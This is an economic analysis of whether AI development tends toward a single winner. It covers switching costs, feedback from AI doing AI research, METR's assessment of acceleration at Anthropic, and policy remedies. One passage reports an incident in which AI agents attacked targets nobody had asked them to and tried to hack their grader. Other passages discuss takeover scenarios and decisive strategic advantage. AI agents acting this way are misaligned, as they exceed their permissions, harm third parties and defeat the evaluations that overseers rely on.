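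Cloud computing looks much less concentrated by market share, but its three leaders have close ties to AI developers. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, sells it chips and computing, and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion, according to Grogan. Amazon gains from Anthropic's growth as both a supplier and a part owner. For now, developers can't switch suppliers as easily as customers can switch developers, though Anthropic has begun to build its own dedicated infrastructure, which may reduce its dependence on Amazon.

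### Agents that know their customers

The strongest reason to doubt that today's competition will last is that AI products are changing in ways that could make them harder to replace. Switching is easy when a chatbot only answers separate questions, but it would take time with an agent that stores years of conversations and has access to the user's email and travel preferences, even if a rival had a slightly better model.

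At the start of 2026, Google began to roll out a service of this kind called Personal Intelligence, which connects the Gemini chatbot to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Lisa suggests that such integration may be the key to keeping customers. It is too early to test this with the card data, because anyone whose first year had ended by April 2026 subscribed well before the launch.

Habit may also draw customers to one developer. Webster (2026), in *The Battle for AI Isn’t About Models. It’s About Habits*, expects people to settle on one AI service, much as they came to do most of their shopping on Amazon. Most consumers still chose ChatGPT when they had a choice, according to Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* (2026) says the tools people use at work influence what they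 use at home, which could help a developer that leads among businesses win consumers too.

High retention slows a leader's loss of share to a better rival. Suppose a leader has 80% of a market that has stopped growing, and a better rival wins 60% of the customers who choose again, while the leader wins the rest. After one year, the leader's share falls to 58% if 45% of customers stay with their current service, but only to about 76% if 91% stay.

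Higher switching costs protect developers' existing market shares. But an agent's memory of one customer doesn't attract others, so it doesn't raise γ. Agents that arrange meetings or payments with one another might raise γ through a network effect, unless they work equally well with rival developers' agents.

Connected accounts may also be less of a barrier to switching than they seem. A customer can give a new agent access to the same email and calendar within minutes, if the company that runs those accounts allows it. Past conversations and learned preferences are harder to move, though a capable agent could read an exported history and learn most of what it needs. How easily customers can switch therefore depends heavily on whether developers let them export their records, and whether Google gives rival agents the same access to Gmail as its own.

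## Whether AI that does AI research makes the leader pull away

Customers who can switch easily still need a comparable service to switch to. If one developer's models moved far ahead of the rest, easy switching would only help it win faster. This would most likely happen through AI that does AI research. The developer with the best models would have the best automated researchers, which would build still better models. This loop needs neither network effects nor data from users, which makes it the strongest route to a single winner in capability.

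Whether the leader pulls away depends partly on γ, applied here to capability instead of customers. If each developer improves at a rate proportional to capability^γ and γ is above 1, the leader has a higher percentage growth rate than the others. But research can also speed up for every developer at once, without helping the leader more than the others. Most of the evidence so far is about speed, and much less is about γ.

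### Two developers on the same curve

Suppose two developers start with capabilities of 1 and 0.8, so the leader is 1.25 times as capable. Each developer's capability grows by capability^γ per unit of time, multiplied by a growth constant of 1 for both. The table shows their capabilities after 4 units of time.

| γ | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18.9 | 16.7 | 1.13 | 0.22 |
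| 1 | 54.6 | 43.7 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 | 3,125 | 1,118 | 2.8 | 0.23 |

The delay is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. In each row it is the same at the end as at the start, because both developers move along the same curve. At γ = 1.2, the follower reaches the leader's starting point after 0.23 units and from then on stays 0.23 units behind. The ratio grows only because the leader makes more and more progress in the same amount of time.

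At γ = 1.2, the leader's capability in the equation reaches infinity at time 5 and the follower's at time 5.23. At time 4.9, the leader is about 380 times as capable as the follower. Physical limits would stop real developers before then, but the equation follows the same pattern as the imaginary clocks in the urn model. Unlike the winner in the urn model, who takes every remaining customer, a leader in capability takes nothing from its rival. The rival reaches the same point slightly later unless the leader uses the interval to stop it.

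We therefore can't infer γ from a lag measured in months, since two identical developers keep the same lag whatever γ is. A widening ratio doesn't prove super-linear growth either. Suppose γ is exactly 1, but the follower has fewer chips, so its growth constant is 0.8. After 4 units the ratio has again risen from 1.25 to 2.8, but this time the delay has also grown, from 0.28 to 1.28 units. A growing delay points to a difference in resources or methods, not to the effect of capability on its own growth.

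### When the follower learns from the leader

Real developers also learn from one another. A simple way to model this is to add a catch-up term to the follower's growth, equal to a fraction of its gap with the leader. If the fraction is 0.5 per unit of time and γ is 1, the ratio of leader to follower falls from 1.25 to 1.03 after 4 units, whereas it would stay at 1.25 without the catch-up term.

When γ is above 1, the result depends on whether catching up gets faster as research does. The next table uses γ = 1.2. The fraction stays at 0.5 in the second row, while in the third row it starts at 0.5 and rises in step with the leader's percentage growth rate.

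| Catch-up | Ratio at the start | At time 4 | At time 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 2.8 | 380 |
| Fixed rate | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Speeds up with research | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

If the follower catches up at a fixed rate, it gains ground until shortly after time 3, when the ratio is about 1.12. Then the leader pulls away again, because research has become too fast for catching up to keep pace. If catching up accelerates too, the ratio is certain to keep shrinking as long as the initial fraction is larger than γ − 1, which here is only 0.2. So even a modest flow of knowledge can cancel the leader's advantage, but only if it speeds up along with the research.

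### How much software each doubling of research buys

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, contains the best-known estimate of the feedback. Forethought asked what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training methods and the tools built around a model.

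Its toy model starts with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting shorter, and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

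Forethought uses r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

This number can be converted to γ. If S is the level of software and R is all research done so far, then S is proportional to R^r. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, new research arrives at a rate proportional to S. Software therefore grows in proportion to (S/R) × S. Since R is proportional to S^(1/r), the growth rate is proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), and so

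γ = 2 − 1/r.

The two thresholds coincide, because γ is above 1 exactly when r is.

| Basis | r | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.3 (0.75 to 1.6) |
| Data needed for learning by trial and error | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Forethought's best guess for AI software | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1.75 |
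| The same, with hardware fixed | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |

The first five rows are based on work by Epoch AI, a research group. For image recognition, Epoch compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in the field. Forethought's best guess is higher than the resulting figure because several kinds of software improvement multiply one another, and because efficiency measures miss abilities that earlier systems lacked.

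A head start shrinks at the low end of this range and grows at the high end. Suppose one developer automates its research a month before an otherwise identical rival, and its first doubling takes that month, so it is twice as capable when the rival begins. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and after 300 days the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. With r = 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and by day 75 the leader is more than 14 times as capable. Even in the slower case, Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, so very rapid progress is possible while γ is well below 1.

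These estimates describe a whole field. Image-recognition researchers read one another's papers, so each doubling drew on research from across the field. If r is above 1, the field would accelerate once AI does the research. The leader alone would accelerate only if its own research could replace what it used to learn from others and it kept the results to itself.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

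Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. If progress depends on large experiments, then beyond some point adding more automated researchers will only make the wait for computing time longer.

How much this matters depends on how far labour can substitute for computing power. The table shows three cases in which research labour grows tenfold while the supply of chips stays the same. The last column uses Forethought's range of 1 to 4 for r, before Forethought lowers it to account for fixed hardware.

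| Role of computing power | Increase in research output | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Labour alone is enough | 10 times | 1 to 1.75 |
| Labour and computing matter equally | 3.2 times | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Each experiment needs a fixed amount of both | None | 0 to 0.75 |

In the middle case, γ exceeds 1 only if r is above 2. In the last case, γ can't exceed 1, however productive the research is.

It isn't clear from the data which case is closest to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the relationship between labour and computing power with two models. The two inputs are strong substitutes in one model and strong complements in the other, which is close to the last row of the table.

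Forethought argues that developers could work around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that requirement falls as fast as software improves, chips would no longer be a bottleneck. Developers can also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before starting a run, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

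But the historical estimates of r come from years when hardware was growing quickly. Each increase in the scale of computing may have brought new easy discoveries, which wouldn't appear if hardware stayed fixed. Forethought lowered its range for r to 0.5 to 2 for reasons like this, so γ could be above or below 1.

Training time is another obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because the largest training runs last months. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but not prevent it. Developers could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

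Besides computing, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of data and human labour as possible constraints, since AI may be able to do only some research tasks. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which let a developer run more automated researchers on the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must still do a fifth of the work, and no other work can substitute for it, even unlimited automated labour makes research at most five times as fast.

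A shortage of chips would affect who wins as well as how fast. If γ is 1 and the follower starts at 0.8 but has enough extra chips to raise its growth constant to 1.25, it overtakes the leader in less than one unit of time. In a severe shortage, the developer with the most data centres could therefore beat the one with the best algorithms.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden explosion in AI progress. Such an advantage is a lead large enough to let the project take over the world if it chose to. Kokotajlo assumed a "soft takeoff", in which the transition to advanced AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but happens 10 to 100 times faster.

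The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years one country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. No country got that far ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress runs 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it runs 100 times faster, a 4-month lead would be. Technology companies often have leads of about that length.

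Second, Kokotajlo argued that a project could keep such a lead. It doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone else's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. He expected the pace of research to increase much more than leaks and spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Investors could fund the leader while it sold little. If takeoff was soft, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to take over.

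Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew the central argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two developers that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The delay is fixed, as in the two-developer example.

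Shared discoveries can reduce how far the follower is behind the leader in time, even as the gap in ideas grows. Suppose the leader has 110 ideas and the follower 100, and each gains 10 a year, so the follower is one year behind. Research then becomes ten times faster. Each year, both developers gain the same 90 public ideas, while the leader finds 10 more of its own and the follower finds 9. After a year the leader has 210 ideas and the follower 199. The gap has grown from 10 ideas to 11, but the follower now gains 11 ideas in about 40 days, so it is about 40 days behind instead of a year.

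Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produced only a small part of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century. But he thought it would probably be enough for a single company to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began.

The original argument and the review correspond to different rows of the catch-up table. If rivals learn mainly through leaks and spies, and these don't speed up, a leader with γ above 1 eventually pulls away. If they learn mainly from research that everyone publishes, catching up speeds up along with the research. In replies to comments on the review, Kokotajlo accepted that slow leaks would help the leader, but was unsure whether they would help it enough. Much depends on how many discoveries developers publish.

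### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

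METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

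Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported seeing no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That finding bears most directly on γ, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

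The published figure measures speed, so converting it to a value of γ would also require knowing how much capability had grown in the meantime. If a developer's percentage growth rate doubled while its capability rose fourfold, γ would be 1.5. If capability rose a hundredfold, γ would be only 1.15. We can't tell from benchmark scores which is closer to the truth, because nobody has agreed on what it means for one model to be four times as capable as another. Both calculations also assume that growing capability caused the whole speed-up.

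Researchers' own output has probably accelerated more than model progress has. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that capability comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have become two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the estimate to roughly tenfold to account for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material.

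Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits her estimate. If they are right, most of the benefit to researchers does not carry through to the finished models. We would expect this if a shortage of computing power already limits research, and it is a reason to doubt that γ is far above 1.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. Either way, the amount of code merged measures how fast people work, and doesn't show whether better models make the next improvement easier to find.

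Signs of faster progress appeared before METR's assessment. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the history of four capability measures with several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, the kind of curve that γ above 1 produces. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, but Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single new technique can raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising as capabilities improve.

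### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, 2026, it amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

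Anthropic had been more cautious in August. Its public risk report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

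A threshold of this kind concerns one company's speed compared with its own past speed, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all cross it on the same day without changing who leads.

### Whether Anthropic is leaving the others behind

In the assessment's one comparison with other companies, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation shows whether the gap between Anthropic and its rivals has grown.

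If Anthropic was behind some of its rivals in late 2025, part of its rapid rise may also have come from catching up. A developer that learns from others grows unusually fast while it is behind, which is the opposite of what γ above 1 predicts.

Whether the leader pulls away depends heavily on whether its rivals speed up too. If a rival is six months behind and both companies start to progress twice as fast at once, the rival is only three months behind, because it covers the same distance in half the time. If only the leader doubles its speed, then a year later the rival needs 18 months at its own pace to reach the leader's position. Outsiders can't yet tell which is happening, because not every rival has a published equivalent of METR's access to Anthropic.

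The visible gaps between developers have been short. Fourteen companies passed the original GPT-4 within 19 months of its release. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model about four months after OpenAI previewed it, and the best open-weight models are still only months behind. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

A newcomer like xAI could hardly have done this by repeating the leaders' research. In the two-developer example with γ = 1.2, a company that starts with 1% of the leader's capability takes 7.6 units of time to reach the leader's starting point, and by then the leader's capability has already become infinite. xAI had plenty of money, but it also began with much of what others had learned, so its rise is better evidence of a strong catch-up term than of a low γ.

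Some of that knowledge is public. Published papers describe methods, and open-weight models let anyone inspect and adapt a working system. More spreads when researchers change jobs, because they know which experiments failed as well as which succeeded. Microsoft's deal with Inflection brought it most of that company's staff at once. A developer can also train its model to imitate the answers of a rival's model, without seeing the rival's code or trained parameters. This copies the model's abilities more readily than the research methods behind them, so it may help a follower catch up without helping it take the lead.

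Anthropic's redactions show that it thinks such knowledge is valuable. It told METR that they protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is evidence that rivals could still catch up by learning what Anthropic knows, and that Anthropic is trying to keep them from learning it, much as Kokotajlo expected a leading project to do.

Keeping its best models in-house would help the leader more than keeping its methods secret. Rivals can't imitate a model they have no access to, or rent it for their own research. Measured lags would also be misleading, because they compare only the models that each company has released. Mowshowitz reports that the case for acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when its unreleased models are included. The public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

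A leader that withholds its best models gives up the revenue they would bring. Kokotajlo assumed in 2019 that investors could keep a project going for about five years. Anthropic's spending commitments would make that difficult, and rivals can study each model it sells.

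## What concentration among a few developers would mean

A developer that keeps its best model in-house can have a modest market share and still control the most capable AI. Suppose two companies sell equally good models and each has half of all sales, but one also has an unreleased model that is a year ahead. The HHI is 5,000 with or without that model, so a regulator who looked only at sales would think the companies were evenly matched.

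Developers may hold models back to save scarce chips, to speed up their own research or because they consider the models dangerous. The last reason is disputed. The investor David Sacks complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). If Amodei is right about the danger, holding models back for safety will concentrate their capabilities in the companies that build them.

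Customers may have many sellers to choose from even if those sellers depend on a few suppliers. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to gain from AI because developers need more and more of their cloud services. A market of ten developers with 10% of sales each would have an HHI of only 1,000, but if all ten rented from the same three companies, those three could decide which developers were able to grow.

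*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the market, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much a competitive one costs to build.

| Future | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where the advantage lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Fields with proprietary data |
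| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers |

Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify the valuations of today's frontier developers. Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four scenarios, so policymakers who look only at competition between chatbots could miss the most lasting concentration.

### Prices and research

Egan and colleagues' estimate that a 10% price rise cuts demand by 46% gives a rough idea of how much competition saves customers. If the estimate applies when one developer alone raises its price, and customers are equally sensitive at every price, the most profitable price is about 1.28 times the cost of serving a customer, so a service that costs $10 a month to run would sell for about $12.80. If a single developer faced no close substitute, and a 10% price rise reduced its demand by only about 15%, its most profitable price for the same service would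 be about $30.

However, the $2.80 margin also has to pay for research. If there were many similar sellers, the margin might be too small to fund frontier models at all. A single seller could afford the research but would have less reason to do it. A few firms may spend heavily and duplicate one another's work. In the earlier example of Sutton's theory, three firms together spent about $87 billion a year on competing research.

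AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* rejects the idea that the number of firms determines how much they innovate. It follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms innovate to reshape markets, so current market structure results from past innovation. High margins can attract challengers, as they attracted Amazon. This is a good reason not to treat a high HHI as proof of harm. The argument is less reassuring when γ is well above 1, because a challenger then needs a far better product.

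### Safety with one developer or several

Competition can push developers to release models before testing them properly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower pace but each falls behind if it slows alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every lab to pause training for six months. None did. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

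A lead gives a developer some room for caution. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the developer can spend up to six months on safety work without being overtaken. But once research speeds up everywhere, the same lead in capability gives it less time. A developer that expects a single winner, and believes a small lead will become permanent, also has more reason to cut testing short, even if that belief is wrong.

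A single developer with no close rival could take its time, but its faults would reach every customer. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the failures are independent, and customers are evenly divided. With one developer, there is a 5% chance each year that a failure affects every customer. With two, that chance falls to 0.25%, but there is a 9.5% chance that a failure affects half of them.

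| Developers | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail | Customers exposed to each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | All |
| 3 | 14% | 1 in 8,000 | A third |
| 10 | 40% | Practically zero | A tenth |

The average number of customers exposed is the same in every row, but the safest row depends on the kind of failure. If one rogue system anywhere could do catastrophic damage, fewer developers are better, and each of three developers would have to fail about a third as often as a single developer for the risk to be the same. If the worst case is that hospitals, banks and power grids all fail at once because they rely on one model, several developers are better.

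Recent experience gives some support to the first worry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also reported similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. If developers share methods and therefore flaws, their failures aren't independent, and having ten of them protects customers less than the table suggests.

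Overseers can watch a few companies more easily than many. The White House needed only six signatures for its voluntary accord on AI safety in September 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and because skilled evaluators are scarce, they could cover a few companies more easily than many. But if there were only one developer, evaluators would have no other company to compare it with, and a government that depended on its models would struggle to order the company to stop.

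Rivals can improve one another's safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei recalls asking recruits who had chosen Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. Those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He argues that this pressure is strongest when it comes from the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The pressure depends on recruits having a choice of employers, so it would disappear if one developer won the whole market.

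### Political power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores how market power in AI could become political power. He treats his scenario as an unlikely catastrophe, not a forecast. In it, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals first exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI matters for national security, they also become partners of the state. Eventually they can punish a country by cutting off the AI that does much of its work, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

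Such a threat would work best for a single supplier. Three independent developers would have to act together, and with ten, the country could switch to another. Carvalho accepts that this part of his argument depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading models. The short gaps between today's developers therefore weaken this part for now, although a government could still use a few companies against its opponents if those companies depend on it.

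His second concern applies no matter how many developers there are or how fiercely they compete. Throughout history, the powerful have needed other people as workers and soldiers, which gave those people some bargaining power. If AI and robots replaced them, elites would have less reason to support public education or democratic rights. Carvalho therefore proposes political reforms, including choosing some legislators at random from the population, and wants advanced countries outside the United States to build their own AI. He also wants competition authorities to try to limit the accumulation of economic control, which could mean blocking a merger that today's consumer-focused test would allow because it lowers prices.

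AI could also concentrate the industries that use it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and hard to pass on, such as what a shopkeeper knows about the neighbourhood. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data and letting a company's head office process far more of it.

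Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and N local managers who must decide how much effort to invest. If managers' knowledge can't be transferred, they should own the local assets, because ownership gives them a reason to invest. If it can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here K is the number of sites headquarters can process, and λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the sites. α is the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone. With ten cafés and α = 0.2, if headquarters can process only five cafés (K = 5), λ must be about 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, a λ of 1.24 is enough.

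Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, for example, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when each shop should mix dough and give away samples. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that people may keep an advantage in rare situations and that laws may require human decisions. Their mechanism also differs from a race between AI developers, since a few giant café chains could buy their AI from many competing sellers.

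### Policies that act on the feedback

If a larger developer improves faster because it has more users, sharing data lowers γ. Suppose a leader has data from 80% of users, its only rival has data from the other 20%, and each attracts new customers in proportion to its data raised to the power 1.2. The leader wins about 84% of new customers, so its share grows. If it has to give the rival half of its data, the ratio of their data falls from 4:1 to 4:3. The leader then wins only about 59% of new customers, and its share shrinks. The judge in the Google search case ordered a limited version of this remedy.

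Portability, which lets customers take their records to a rival, makes switching easier but doesn't by itself lower γ. If γ stays above 1, easier switching brings a single winner sooner. Interoperability does more to lower γ where network effects are strong, because it lets users of a small service reach everyone on the large one.

Merger control protects entrants that a leader would otherwise buy. It needs to cover deals that stop short of an acquisition, such as Microsoft's with Inflection. It could matter most after a bust. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Even without mergers, a bust could also raise γ if investors stopped funding research that smaller developers can't cover from revenue.

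Blocking every purchase of a failing developer might cause the weaker companies to close, so the choice of buyer matters. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, which gives an HHI of 3,000, and the third-largest runs out of money. Selling it to the leader would raise the HHI to 4,600, compared with 3,400 if the smallest developer bought it.

Open models help followers catch up by spreading what leading developers have learned, and public computing helps by letting newcomers do their own research. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could keep supporting innovation even if the infrastructure boom ended in a crash. But a developer can't recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it, so sharing models this way may make misuse harder to control.

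### How developers can defeat a policy

Developers can change their prices in response to these policies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to a company building an application. A rival's model arrives in the second period. The more the application company uses the first model, the better it learns to adapt that model, which makes it reluctant to switch. Openness, meaning the information, tools and rights the developer provides, makes adaptation cheaper now but the rival's model easier to adopt later.

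The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

- When learning is weak, it charges a high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that the customer will leave.
- When learning is stronger, it keeps the fee high but restricts openness to make leaving harder.
- When learning is very strong, it charges a low fee and is fairly open, because a customer with enough experience will stay anyway.

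Suppose a government requires full openness. In the last case, the developer may no longer be able to keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. It raises the fee, and the application company may invest less than before despite the extra openness. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the immediate loss is greater than the later gain from easier switching. Otherwise, the requirement helps or does no harm. The trap can disappear if the company can apply its experience to the rival's model, so common tools and formats might make a disclosure rule work better.

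Subsidies can fail in a similar way. Suppose an application company owes a developer a fee of $10 per unit of use, and the government starts paying $1 of it. The subsidy makes a high fee more attractive to the developer, which may raise the fee to $11.50 and restrict openness. The application company then pays $10.50, more than before the subsidy, and finds the model harder to adapt. But a small subsidy can benefit everyone if the developer was already charging a high fee and limiting openness.

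These results come from a model with one established developer, one entrant and one customer, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They support attaching conditions to public money, one of the few measures Gahntz expects to help in most of his four futures. For example, a condition that froze the fee would prevent the increase to $11.50.

### Regulating developers directly

If one developer has already won, lowering γ may take years to reduce its share. Meanwhile, a regulator could cap its prices, make it serve competitors on equal terms or separate its models from its applications. Separation has a drawback, because in Xu and colleagues' model a merger between the developer and the application company removes the fee between them. The merger benefits users when learning is strong, but can harm them when learning is weak because it rules out a rival model that might be easier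 to adapt.

Safety rules can apply whether or not the market is concentrated. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Sacks objects that a regulator would create long approval queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Another common worry is that only large companies can afford to comply.

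The cost of complying with safety rules would reduce the number of firms much more in some markets than in others. In the $100 billion example of Sutton's theory, suppose the rules add $1 billion a year to each firm's existing entry cost of $1 billion. The number of firms that can survive falls from 15 to 9 if research attracts relatively few customers (r = 0.9), but stays at 3 if research attracts many (r = 1.3), because the cost of research had already kept other firms out. If frontier AI is the second kind of market, safety rules may reduce competition very little.

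### Competition law and an agreement to slow down

Developers could try to escape their race by agreeing to slow down, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such agreements. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, which proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

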